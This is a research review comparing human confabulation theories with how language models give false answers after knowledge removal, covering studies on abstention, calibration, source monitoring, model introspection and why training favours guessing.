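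The model's judgement, J, was scored by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which Fleming and Dolan use for confidence ratings. Here, AUROC measures how often a correct answer has a higher J than a wrong one, with 0.5 meaning chance. If the model answers three questions correctly, with J values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrongly, with values of 0.7 and 0.3, there are six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher J in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

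| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% | 22% | 0.519 | 0.503 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 41% | 0.529 | 0.494 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% | 51% | 0.739 | 0.519 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 60% | 0.724 | 0.682 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% | 72% | 0.762 | 0.766 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 72% | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 74% | 76% | 0.672 | 0.634 |

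After training on new facts, all seven models answered more questions correctly, but six became worse at judging whether they knew the answer. The size of the drop varied. The two smallest models were close to chance from the start, so they had little room to get worse. Three others dropped by between 0.026 and 0.042, and only the 3B model lost this ability almost completely. Further training on the judgement itself more than made up for the loss in every model.

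In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues taught the 7B model the answers to 5,000 trivia questions and tested it on 1,000 others. The training lowered its accuracy on the other questions from 67% to 55%. The AUROC of its judgments about whether it could answer them fell from 0.688 to 0.519, and it judged almost every question answerable. In three repeats with a larger batch size, the AUROC fell less, to about 0.63. The accidental loss of accuracy is the closest thing in the study to knowledge removal, and it did not make the model more cautious.

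A method that edits facts directly in the weights had a similar but weaker effect. After the team used it to insert 200 facts, accuracy on those facts rose from 3.5% to 64%, and the AUROC fell from 0.594 to 0.553.

All of these experiments set out to add facts, not remove them. If a model's judgement of what it knows lagged behind its knowledge, adding facts would make the judgement too cautious, while removing them would make it too confident and so lead to confabulation. The 7B model in the table fits the prediction for added facts, since the share of its correct answers that it had expected to get wrong rose from 20% to 39%. But the 32B model became more overconfident. It expected to succeed on 73% of the questions it then failed, up from 62%. A lag therefore doesn't explain all the errors, and these results don't show which kind of error removing facts would cause.

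Fu and colleagues also tested what affects the judgement of a 7B model whose judgement they had trained. They put short contexts before 1,460 questions, excluding contexts that contained the answer. The average J was 0.18 with unrelated words, 0.67 with related words, and 0.77 with false but related sentences, although the model answered slightly fewer questions correctly with the false sentences than with no context. Among 1,149 questions that the model got wrong in all 16 attempts, J also tended to be higher when the model kept giving the same wrong answer. The team did not run these tests on the model before its judgement training, so that training may have made it sensitive to these cues.

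These findings support the second prediction, that false answers will cluster where the subject is familiar but the detail is missing. The Karpathy example shows how this can happen. *ShadowBench* suggests that a model can remain familiar with a person after a removal, and related material makes a model judge a question more answerable. None of these studies varied how much information about a person remained after a removal, so they did not test the prediction directly.

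The prediction also seems to require a model that abstains on unfamiliar names by default. Yuan and colleagues' reference model made up answers about unfamiliar authors, so a familiar name cannot have been necessary for confabulation. That model may not have abstained by default, in which case a familiar name would have had nothing to suppress.

### What makes a model abstain

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) uses ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema, to study the choice between abstaining and answering. Some questions concern well-known facts from before the training cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends. Others concern obscure facts from before the cutoff, and the rest are meant to concern later events. Without the obscure facts, it would be hard to tell whether a model abstains because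 it lacks the answer or because the question mentions a recent year. The paper mainly tests Qwen3-1.7B, a small model.

| Questions | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known, before the cutoff | 89 | 0 | 54 | 143 |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 51 | 0 | 102 | 153 |
| After the cutoff | 95 | 147 | 246 | 488 |
| All | 235 | 147 | 402 | 784 |

The model answered 51.3% of the questions wrongly and abstained on 18.8%. Every abstention was on a question about events after the cutoff, even though the model got two thirds of the obscure questions about earlier events wrong. For example, it said that Konrad Adenauer, rather than Willy Brandt, was Chancellor of West Germany from 1969 to 1974. Whether the model abstained seems to have depended more on signs that a question was about recent events than on whether it had the answer. Those signs were not enough on their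 own, though, since the model also gave 246 wrong answers about events after the cutoff.

Some of the answers counted as abstentions were false denials. In one, the model said that there was no United States Attorney General as of February 2025. The model had graded its own answers. When an AI research tool with web search regraded them, it reclassified 38 of the 147 abstentions as wrong answers. It also found 12 abstentions that the model had missed, so the zeros in the table may be slightly too low. The cutoff categories are also imperfect, because 107 of the "later" questions have answers dated before the stated cutoff.

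Kazei next trained a simple classifier on the model's internal representation at the end of each question, before the model began its reply. The classifier predicted whether the model would abstain or answer wrongly, with 89.4% accuracy. As a control, other classifiers were given only the question's wording and labels such as its subject area. The best reached 82.0%. Much of the first classifier's apparent success therefore came from the question, but the representation added some information.

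Just before Qwen replies, its representation indicates fairly well whether it will abstain, but adds much less about whether an answer will be correct. In predicting correctness, the classifier reached 82.4%, against 80.0% for the best control, and on the obscure questions a control did slightly better.

To test whether the abstention signal has any effect, Kazei pushed the representation towards abstention just before the first token. On 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, a push about as large as the representation itself made 97% of the replies open with words typical of an abstention, such as "As of", but only 30% were abstentions. For example, when asked who directed the film *Emilia Pérez* (Jacques Audiard), the model had originally named Luis Llosa. After the push, it began with "As of 2024" but still gave a wrong name, Miguel Ángel Martínez.

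Kazei got about the same effect with a much simpler control, which forced the first word of the reply without changing the model's representations. Starting with "As" turned 37% of the replies into abstentions, and starting with "No" turned 27%. With only 30 questions, these figures are too close to the internal push's 30% to show a difference. The push therefore seems to work mainly by changing the opening word, after which the model continues as usual and may still name a director. This fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that training a model to say "I don't know" changed the start of its replies much more than the facts behind them.

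The opposite push turned 77% of 30 abstentions into wrong answers at its strongest setting and left 93% of correct answers correct. If the model had been abstaining on questions whose answers it knew, suppressing the abstentions should have produced more correct answers than it did. Pushes in random directions had little effect at moderate strength, so the result depends on the direction of the push.

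Kazei concludes that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default, the reverse of what Anthropic found in Haiku. Llama 3.2 3B behaves more like Haiku, and abstained on 97.5% of the later-event questions that it failed to answer correctly. Differences in training probably explain this. Meta trained Llama 3 on examples of declining questions that it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and Kazei found nothing similar in the published description of Qwen3. Ferrando and colleagues point out that Google's report on Gemma 2 mentions training data that encourages refusals. On the later-event questions, Gemma abstained more readily than Qwen but less readily than Llama.

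Llama's representations also contained more information than Qwen's about whether the model's answer would be right. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, Llama's representations improved the prediction of correctness by 24.9 percentage points over the controls, compared with 4.4 for Qwen's. A larger Qwen model gained 5.8 points, so size alone doesn't explain the gap. But Llama and Qwen differ in much more than this stage of training, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

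The first prediction was that if a system loses a fact but keeps a working check, it will abstain. For models, this should be limited to cases where the check responds to the missing fact itself and training has connected the check to abstention. Haiku's recognition features respond to the person, so they can work normally and still fail to prevent a false answer about that person's papers. Qwen has a signal for abstention, but it depends heavily on whether a question seems recent, so removing an old fact would do little to trigger it.

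This may help explain why Sun and colleagues' model abstained so often and Gu and colleagues' RMU model so rarely. Sun and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, from a family of models that Meta had trained to decline questions they would get wrong. They also flattened the model's answers about each person across many questions, which may have weakened its familiarity with the person as well as its knowledge of single facts. Either difference could have affected how often the models abstained, so the prediction is plausible but untested.

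### Confidence after a removal

A model that never abstains might still give its false answers lower probabilities. Shukla and Modi (2026), in *Calibration vs Decision Making*, tested this by removing TOFU authors from Llama-3.1-8B and asking questions with four possible answers. They took the probability of the model's chosen answer as its confidence, sorted the answers into bins by confidence, and computed the expected calibration error:

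ECE = sum over bins of (share of all answers in the bin) × |share correct − average confidence|

If a model's average confidence in one bin is 90% and it gets 60% of those answers right, the gap is 0.30. An error of zero means that confidence matches accuracy in every bin. The table shows results for the smallest removal, which covered two authors. Gradient difference is gradient ascent with a retain loss.

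| Model | Accuracy on removed authors | Calibration error on removed authors | Calibration error on retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 67.5% | 0.174 | 0.040 |
| Reference model | 55.0% | 0.212 | 0.047 |
| Gradient ascent | 40.0% | 0.266 | 0.032 |
| Gradient difference | 42.5% | 0.239 | 0.026 |
| NPO | 40.0% | 0.245 | 0.029 |

Calibration stayed good after removal for the retained authors, as Shukla and Modi emphasise, but the calibration error for the removed authors rose with all three methods. The reference model also had a higher error than the original model, so part of the increase may come from lacking the facts. The remaining difference, between 0.03 and 0.05, could be damage from the removal.

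Noise may also explain part of the gap between the last two columns. Two authors provide only 40 questions, and with so few answers in each bin, the share correct will differ from the average confidence by chance even if the model is perfectly calibrated. This inflates the calibration error for the removed authors. The reference model also answered more questions correctly than the unlearned models did, and separating a loss of knowledge from a loss of judgement would require comparing models with equal accuracy.

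A well-calibrated model cannot necessarily tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that knew nothing about the authors would be well calibrated if it gave every option a probability of 25%, because it would be right about a quarter of the time. Its AUROC would be 0.5, because its confidence would be the same for every answer. A model that was far too confident throughout could still have a high AUROC if it was slightly less confident in its wrong answers.

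The third prediction, that confidence in false answers will track accuracy poorly after knowledge removal, is therefore still open. Confidence already tracks accuracy poorly in some models from which nothing has been removed. On ConfabQA, Qwen's correct answers had an average probability of about 0.90 per token and the rest about 0.86, with a large overlap. The model was about 95% confident per token in its claim about Adenauer. Poor tracking after a removal would be weak evidence that the removal caused it unless the same model had judged its answers better beforehand.

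Korsakoff patients predicted their memory performance poorly but judged the accuracy of their answers fairly well after giving them. Fu and colleagues found a similar contrast in one experiment, which asked a model to judge whether it could solve each of 440 maths problems. Its AUROC was 0.60 when it saw only the question, 0.74 when it also saw three quarters of its own written reasoning, and 0.91 when it saw all of it. The same improvement may not occur for removed facts, because a model can check the steps in a written solution but has almost nothing to check in a made-up occupation.

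## Source confusion in patients and in models

A failed check can explain why a false answer gets through, but not where its content comes from. In patients, much of that content comes from real memories. The retired psychiatrist who kept leaving therapy sessions to see her patients, for example, had treated patients before she retired. Three clinical accounts try to explain how a real memory is recalled in the wrong context, and they suggest a prediction about what a model will output after a fact is removed.

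### Judging where a memory came from

In 1993, Johnson and colleagues set out the source-monitoring framework, which holds that people infer where a memory came from from its qualities. According to *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), a study of whether people remember what they created with and without AI, these qualities include perceptual detail, time and place, emotion, and traces of the mental work that produced the content. Memories of things imagined tend to have less perceptual detail and more traces of mental work than memories of things seen.

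Psychologists test part of this ability, called reality monitoring, with pairs of words. Participants see some pairs complete, such as "bread" and "butter", but for others they see only the first word and imagine the second. Later they say which second words they saw and which they imagined. People do well above chance but still make many mistakes, and they tend to believe they saw words they only imagined. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) explain in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* that related words are especially confusing because the second word comes to mind without effort. It therefore leaves few traces of the thinking that produced it, and people can mistake it for a word they saw.

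Similar sources are also hard to tell apart. *The AI Memory Gap* describes an experiment by Landau and Marsh in which participants alternated between solving word puzzles and copying sentences from the experimenter. The participants later attributed a large share of the material to the wrong source.

The framework could explain many provoked confabulations. If a patient's memories have lost most of their detail, a scene from a film and a scene from the patient's own life may seem equally real. The framework is less able to explain why some patients act on false ideas. Schnider cites a later study by Johnson and colleagues as evidence that source-memory tests do not predict which patients will do so.

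### Deciding whether a memory applies now

Schnider's own account concerns the narrower question of whether a memory applies to the present. His test uses a long series of pictures, some of which recur. In the first run, participants say whether they have already seen each picture. Familiarity is enough to answer correctly, because any familiar picture must be a repeat. The second run uses the same pictures in a new order, and participants say which ones have already appeared in that run. Every picture is now familiar, so they have to sense whether the familiarity comes from the current run or the previous one.

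Healthy people find this easy. The 19 participants tested by Liverani and colleagues correctly rejected 98–99% of first appearances in the first run and 96–97% in the second. Patients who act on false ideas do much worse in the second run than in the first. They say they have already seen pictures that are appearing for the first time in that run, even though they get a break of 30 to 60 minutes between runs and healthy participants get only one minute. Other amnesic patients do about as well in the second run as in the first.

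The patients who made more of these errors were also more disoriented, and individual patients stopped confabulating as their performance returned to normal. The recoveries are good evidence because each patient serves as their own control, although two separate abilities could recover together as the same part of the brain heals.

Recordings of brain activity in healthy people suggest that the filter works early. First appearances in the second run produce a distinctive response after 200–300 milliseconds, while signs of recognition come at 400–600 milliseconds. Schnider concludes that the brain determines whether a memory applies to the present before the person knows what the memory is.

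He locates this filter in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, and compares it to extinction, in which an animal stops responding to a signal that no longer brings a reward. The psychiatrist kept looking for the patients she expected, even though she never found them. In a related experiment, amnesic patients had to predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. The confabulators learned this as well as the other patients, but had more trouble switching to the other face when the target moved.

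Schnider also proposes an explanation for some false memories. If the brain stores an unfiltered thought as though it referred to reality, the patient may later remember an event that they had only talked about. Schnider places the mistake at the time the patient first had the thought, whereas under the source-monitoring framework it would occur later, when the patient judges the memory.

### Taking a habit for a single event

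Gianfranco Dalla Barba and Valentina La Corte propose a third account in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*. They distinguish between thinking of something as unique and thinking of it as one of many. You can think of a pen on a desk as the particular pen you bought last week or as just a pen. In their view, confabulating patients mistake something that happened many times, usually a habit, for one particular event. A man who went to work every day for years says he went yesterday.

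Their main instrument is the Confabulation Battery, a set of questions about a patient's past, present and future. Twenty patients with different illnesses and brain lesions confabulated about all three. Most of the false memories were plausible, and fewer than 5% were bizarre. One patient, MG, was waiting for a brain scan when he told the radiologist that he had brought a friend to the hospital that day. The friend did not exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing. Another, MB, said he had to buy clothes and tried to leave his room because a taxi was supposedly waiting downstairs.

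Knowing a patient's habits is not enough to tell whether his false answer is a misplaced memory or a guess. Someone who worked for 30 years would usually have been right to say that he worked last Tuesday. If he says so now and is wrong, he could be remembering a real working day and assigning it to the wrong date, or just giving the most likely answer to the question.

### Where the accounts conflict

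| Account | What goes wrong | Main test | What it explains best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source monitoring | The person misjudges where content came from | Telling seen words from imagined ones | False details in answers and retold stories |
| Reality filtering | The brain fails to mark a memory as irrelevant to the present | Two runs of the same pictures | False ideas that patients act on |
| Temporal account | The person takes a habit for a single event | Questions about past, present and future | Plausible false memories of the patient's own life |

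All three accounts could explain the psychiatrist's case, but they differ on what has gone wrong. Judging a memory's source takes conscious effort and involves the side of the frontal lobes, whereas Schnider's filter is automatic and depends on the orbitofrontal cortex. He stresses that the filter does not identify which past episode a memory belongs to. Dalla Barba and La Corte treat errors about the past, present and future as one disorder of personal time, and they disagree with Schnider over whether a patient without a hippocampus can confabulate.

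For a comparison with language models, the three accounts differ mainly in the subject matter they cover. Reality filtering and the temporal account explain little about false details in fairy tales and Bible stories, and Dalla Barba and La Corte point out that general knowledge is usually fairly well preserved in patients who confabulate. Source monitoring therefore comes closest to describing a chatbot's errors.

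### A fourth prediction

The clinical accounts suggest a fourth prediction, that a model's false answers will attach real material to the wrong person, time or source. For example, if a developer removes a model's knowledge of what Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father did for a living, the model should answer with the job of another author's father, or of Hsiao's mother.

This is an inference from patients, and none of the studies of unlearned models described here was designed to test it. The model may instead be guessing from what is common for people of that kind, or its answer may contain remnants of the removed fact. TOFU's invented authors provide examples of all three possibilities.

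### Guesses, borrowed facts and remnants

Yuan and colleagues asked a model to name the author born in Kuwait City on a given day in 1956. The correct answer was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. After NPO removed two authors, the model answered "Fatima Al-Sabah" and filled the rest of the sentence with details from the question. Al-Sabah is the name of Kuwait's ruling family, so the birthplace alone could have suggested it. The dataset makes such guesses easy because Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 choose each author's name to suit their birthplace, gender and year of birth.

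The false book titles also look like guesses. An NPO model wrongly credited Takashi Nakamura with titles including "The Unseen Shadows", and "shadows" was among the words GPT-4 overused in the first trial of TOFU. Another NPO model was asked about Yevgeny Grimkov, whom it was supposed to remember. It said he had written five novels, not the correct nine, and then listed six titles, two of them repeats. "Synthetic Dawn: Iterations of Self" and "Crimson Dawn: Iterations of Reality" look like the same template filled in twice.

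The makeup artist is harder to explain. It is an unusual job for a father, so a guess based on how common each job is would probably have been different. The reference model that gave this answer had learned facts about 180 other authors, whose parents' jobs Maini and colleagues had fixed in advance. It may have reproduced the job of one of those parents, or it may have learned that parents in these biographies tend to have unexpected jobs and guessed accordingly, but we can't tell which from the answer alone.

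*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) gives a clearer case of borrowing. One of TOFU's fictional authors has a florist for a father. After the removal, a model said that the mother was a florist and the father was a chef. The florist's job is a correct detail attached to the wrong parent, as predicted, while the chef's job is presumably a guess. The paper also lists generic answers and answers that still contain part of the removed fact.

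Some training methods deliberately attach facts to the wrong person. Sun and colleagues trained their obfuscated model on passages about other people with Benedetto Varchi's name inserted, and the model then gave his birthplace as New York City. If that birthplace came from one of the passages, the answer fits the prediction, but only because the researchers had attached the wrong facts to his name. When Eldan and Russinovich's model called Harry Potter a British actor, the answer could have come from facts about Daniel Radcliffe, who played him, or been a guess based on an English name.

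Unlearning also commonly leaves remnants of the knowledge. *Confess What You Know* (2026) tests a method that first asks a model what it knows about a person and then uses the answers as the forget set. The answer to one question about Hsiao is that she is part of the LGBTQ+ community. Two simpler ways of building the forget set and a version of the method missing one step all left this fact in place. After another incomplete version, the model answered that Hsiao "identifies as a female". Only the full method made the model express uncertainty.

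The paper counts "female" as fabricated, but it could be a surviving fact about Hsiao, given in reply to the wrong question. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a model trained to forget Hsiao still called her "she" in an otherwise correct answer.

*ShadowBench* suggests that models can retain facts about a person whose name they can no longer produce. After unlearning with NPO, models still named popular people in more than 74% of their reasoning traces. They never named the lesser-known people, yet they still answered 60–90% of the questions about them correctly. The paper concludes that the models had kept direct links between a person's attributes, such as a job and an award. In principle, a model could attach these facts to someone else, although the study did not look for this.

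### Facts with many connections

If models borrow from related facts, the number of connections a fact has should influence what replaces it. Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, studied these connections in two domains, the Harry Potter books and US senators from 2000 to 2010. They built a network for each domain by linking names that appear together in the books or in Wikipedia articles. They then scored every question by the names in it:

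score = sum over names of (times mentioned) × 0.85^(steps to the nearest central figure)

A question that mentions Harry once (zero steps) and a minor character two steps from any central figure scores 1 + 0.85², or about 1.72. The team took 300 questions about Harry Potter from Eldan and Russinovich and wrote 300 about senators. They worded each question four ways and tested four models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights. To remove the knowledge, they used the substitution method from *Who's Harry Potter?* and gradient ascent with a KL retain loss.

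| Stage | Correlation between score and correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before removal | 0.39 to 0.51 |
| After substitution | 0.16 to 0.33 |
| After gradient ascent | −0.25 to −0.14 |

Before removal, models more often correctly answered questions about better-connected facts. Substitution weakened this relationship, and gradient ascent reversed it. Shah and colleagues think substitution mostly covers up the old answers and leaves the paths to them intact. Gradient ascent, by contrast, keeps altering the weights that well-connected facts share with many others, so it damages those facts most.

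Two of their results don't fit the reversal well. First, in a follow-up, they rewrote low-scoring and high-scoring questions to change their scores. Before the rewriting, the gradient-ascent models answered 13% of the low-scoring questions correctly and 37% of the high-scoring ones, the opposite of what a negative correlation would suggest. Second, wordings that appealed to authority, for example by addressing the model as a Hogwarts records official, had the highest scores on average, yet they raised the share of correct answers in all eight comparisons after gradient ascent, by 5 to 17 percentage points. Rewriting a question to mention another name may also give the model a clue, so a change in its answers may not be due to the connections.

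The study shows that connections matter for what a model loses, but not that the model replaces a lost fact with a neighbouring one. Human-calibrated AI judges sorted the replies into correct ones, plausible but wrong ones, and a third group that Shah and colleagues call hallucinations, which contains text that is incoherent or unrelated to the topic. After gradient ascent, better-connected questions received more of these hallucinations. Shah and colleagues describe them as confident fabrications, but by their own definition many could be incoherent text. A fact borrowed from another senator would count as plausible but wrong, and their main statistical models leave that group out.

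### Telling a borrowed fact from a likely guess

A single answer can rarely settle where it came from, but TOFU would allow a controlled experiment. Suppose that one retained author resembles Hsiao closely, with the same birthplace and genre, and has a makeup artist for a father. A second author is quite unlike her, and that author's father is a baker. Researchers could train one model on these biographies and another on a version in which the two fathers swap jobs, then remove Hsiao from both and compare:

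borrowing = P("makeup artist" | similar author's father has the job) − P("makeup artist" | dissimilar author's father has the job)

Both models would have seen one makeup artist and one baker, so a guess based on frequency alone would give a difference near zero. A clearly positive difference would mean the answer depends on the job's connection to someone like Hsiao. Researchers would need to repeat this with many authors, since any one pair might differ for other reasons. They should also run it on reference models that never learned about Hsiao, because models might normally guess by borrowing, even when nothing has been removed.

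On present evidence, the fourth prediction is too narrow. Borrowing happens at least occasionally, but many of the published examples look like guesses or remnants. Dalla Barba and La Corte's account fits the guesses best, since a model that gives a Kuwaiti author a typical Kuwaiti name also presents something general as a particular fact. Only the answers are similar, though, because the patient may have a memory of real working days, while the model needs only to have learned which names go with Kuwait.

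Real material misplaced in time is easier to find when a model keeps written notes. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) studied an agent built on GPT-3.5 Turbo that did simulated household tasks. After each failure, it wrote a note about what had gone wrong, and it read its notes before trying again. In 16 of the 50 environments where it needed notes, it kept writing nearly the same note, and none of the 121 notes from these cases mentioned the object it was supposed to use.

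In one of these cases, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. For its first three attempts, it followed a search plan from an earlier room layout. This is much like the case of the psychiatrist who looked for her patients in the wrong clinic, because the agent acted on a plan that was real but out of date. In another case, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its notes were about a tomato and a microwave. The notes might have come from a different task, or they might have had no particular source.

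The team reran the 16 tasks with a newer model, GPT-4o mini, whose notes always named the right object. It still solved only two, as many as the older model solved without notes. So something besides confusion about the task was also holding the agent back.

### Can a model tell its own words from someone else's?

In the clinical accounts, a real memory leads to confabulation when the person fails to notice that it comes from somewhere else. To test whether models can keep track of sources, Ranjan and colleagues gave the word-pair test to four versions of Google's Gemma 3 and two of Meta's Llama models. For some pairs, the model received both words and had to copy the second. For others, it received only the first and had to generate the second. It then had to identify whether it had generated the second word or been given it, and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

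When the question came straight after each pair, all six models identified their own words perfectly. This score overstates their ability, because the word was still in the text and the models tended to label words as their own when uncertain. In one version of the test, the smallest Gemma model identified only 47.9% of the supplied words as supplied and labelled the rest as its own.

Many of the errors on supplied words occurred because models wrote down a different word from the one they had received, then reasonably labelled it as their own. Once the researchers allowed for this, most models recognised supplied words more than 90% of the time. The exception was again the smallest Gemma, which in one version was close to chance even with words it had copied correctly.

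In the second experiment, the models went through 10 or 20 pairs before any questions about sources. In half of the runs, they were also told after each answer whether it was right.

| Condition after the delay | Own words identified | Supplied words identified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 38.46% | 76.34% | 57.40% |
| Feedback | 56.68% | 56.50% | 56.59% |
| All runs | 47.57% | 66.42% | 57.00% |

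Guessing would give an average of 50%, so the models could barely tell which words were theirs. Ranjan and colleagues interpret the advantage for supplied words as support for the source-monitoring framework, in which material from outside carries richer detail. A simpler explanation is that the models were biased toward answering "supplied". Without feedback, they gave that answer for 76% of the supplied words, but also for 62% of their own. One Gemma model got all of its own words wrong in 376 of 400 runs, as it would if it always answered "supplied". Most models could hardly distinguish the two sources, and only Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, distinguished them well.

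Feedback removed the preference on average but did not make the models more accurate overall. The smallest Gemma model became worse than chance, as if it had learned the rule backwards. Llama 3.3 got better at telling the sources apart in the shorter runs, but its confidence ratings became misleading. Their AUROC was 0.34, which means the model was usually more confident when it was wrong. Across all the models, confidence after the delay barely predicted whether a particular answer was right.

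People also tend to think they saw words they only imagined, and their confidence in those judgements is poor, so the models' pattern seems to resemble the human one. But a person has to remember the word pairs, whereas a model can in principle look back at the conversation, where its own turns are marked. The delayed test therefore measures how well a model uses a record it still has. However, the researchers left the maximum conversation length at the software's default, and if this was too short for the longer runs, the earliest pairs may no longer have been available to the model.

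### Putting words in a model's mouth

Anthropic tested a related ability in a 2025 paper, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The researchers showed a Claude model a sentence and asked which word came to mind, but wrote the answer, for example "bread", into its reply themselves. Then they asked whether the model had meant to say that word. Claude Opus 4.1 normally said the word was an accident.

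Next they changed the model's internal state at a point before the false reply. They had recorded its activity when it was about to talk about bread and subtracted its average activity for other words. When they added the result, the model accepted "bread" as intentional and often made up a reason for choosing it. In one example it noticed that its reason was bizarre and backed away from it.

The team repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the same activity after the false reply had no similar effect, so the model's judgement depended on its state before the word appeared. The model could still copy the original sentence, which suggests the added activity had not simply changed what it read. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, at a layer slightly past the middle of the network.

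This is a fairly good match for source monitoring. The model seems to compare a word with traces of its earlier processing, and false traces make it accept a word it did not produce. The made-up reason resembles the story Henry invented about adopted children to defend a false claim about his marriage. The researchers leave open how much the model relies on a stored intention and how much it reconstructs what it would have said. In either case, the information it uses belongs to the current conversation.

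The ability is unreliable even there. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that Claude Opus 4.5 detected only 9–35% of inserted answers that went against its preferences, though it raised no false alarms.

A model may also have a trace that it doesn't report. In *Latent Introspection*, a model denied that anyone had planted a concept in its earlier activity, although the network contained clear signs of the concept, which faded in the last layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how a model might detect a planted concept, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with almost no increase in false alarms.

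A model can also detect that something is there without being able to identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, planted concepts in large open models, which often detected an anomaly but named the wrong concept. The wrong answers were usually common words for concrete things, such as "apple". The researchers knew which concept they had planted, so they could tell that the models were guessing. If something similar happens after a removal, a model could detect that it once had an answer and still fill the gap with whatever is most common. No one has tested this on removed facts.

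### Why facts in weights are different

A conversation is a weak stand-in for what a model learned in training. Each word in a conversation has a position, and markers show who wrote it. The model can look back at the word itself and at the internal activity that led up to it. Training leaves nothing of this kind behind. In the simplest version, with a fixed step size η, the finished model is

final weights = initial weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)

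where each g is the adjustment calculated from one batch of text. The model keeps only the total, much as a bank balance doesn't show which deposits produced it. Training also rewards a model for predicting the next token, and for most facts it can do that without knowing where it read them. It may learn that a claim came from a certain newspaper if the text says so, but then the source is just another fact, which the model can also get wrong or make up.

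A model's weights do keep at least one clue to when it learned a fact. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, trained a small Llama model on six sets of facts in sequence. The facts were about famous people, but the researchers replaced the names with meaningless strings so the model could not use what it already knew. A simple classifier could then tell from the model's internal activity whether a name came from the first or the last set, with about 90% accuracy on names the classifier had not been trained on. The model itself could report the stage of training with about 80% accuracy, but only after the researchers trained it to.

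The clue faded after 30 more rounds of training on all six sets mixed together, but the classifier still reached about 63% accuracy, when chance was 50%. Training again on one of the old sets moved that set to the "most recent" end of the scale. Names that the model had never seen lay at the opposite end, so the clue may be related to the signal that Ferrando and colleagues found for known and unknown names.

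Removal by gradient ascent exposes the model to the forget set again, although it pushes the weights in the opposite direction from ordinary training. If exposure alone makes a name look recent, removal could make a person seem more familiar to the model just as it erases the facts about them. That would make a false answer more likely. This is a guess, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not remove any knowledge.

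Recency also carries much less information than a source. It might help a model distinguish older facts from newer ones, which is loosely what Schnider's patients cannot do. But the model could not use it to determine whether a fact came from an encyclopaedia or a novel, or which of two people it was about. In TOFU, the model learns about all the authors in the same stage of training, so recency could not separate Hsiao's father from another author's.

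Source confusion in the clinical sense requires a judgement about where something came from, and neither the word-pair test nor the introspection experiment measures that judgement for facts in the weights. To test it directly, researchers could train a model on invented facts from two labelled sources, such as a newspaper and a novel, and teach it to report each fact's source. They would then remove some of the facts and ask the model for both the answer and its source. If the model still got the sources of its remaining facts right but confidently credited its false answers to the newspaper, it would be making the same kind of mistake as the patients.

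## Why training favours answering over admitting ignorance

A model that has lost a fact could avoid confabulating by saying "I don't know". Many models make something up instead. TOFU's reference model did so even though nobody had removed anything from it. Kalai and colleagues' explanation is that pretraining makes errors on rarely mentioned facts very hard to avoid, and later training and testing do little to reward abstaining on them.

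"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's lead author, and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

### Why pretraining produces errors on rare facts

A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow no such patterns, so training on a million of them doesn't make a model better at guessing another person's.

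Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two tasks, generating a statement and judging whether a given statement is valid. The judging test mixes valid statements and randomly chosen false ones in equal numbers. Any language model can take it, if we count a statement as "judged valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. They then prove that

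error rate in generating ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, which include "I don't know". For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, because each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of such statements in real text. If nothing in the data distinguishes true birthdays from false ones, the judge can be wrong almost half the time, and then nearly all the birthdays the model generates will be false.

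For arbitrary facts of this kind they derive a second bound, which holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The singleton rate is the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data. It comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, roughly 20% of future questions about birthdays will concern people whose birthday the model has never seen. A calibrated model states a date about as often as its training text does, and obituaries rarely say that a birth date is unknown. So the model guesses, and with 365 dates to choose from, it is nearly always wrong.

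Kalai and colleagues sum this up by saying that a singleton rate of 20% should lead to errors on at least 20% of birthdays. The full formula gives a lower minimum for small datasets. It is about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with a hundred million, before subtracting δ.

The proof assumes error-free training text, one wording per fact, and independent answers. Real text contains errors, which would make models err more. Rarity doesn't explain every error, though. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, point out that most publications appear many times, on personal web pages and in other papers' references, yet models often invent references. They suggest that a neural network may simply store titles less reliably than a database does.

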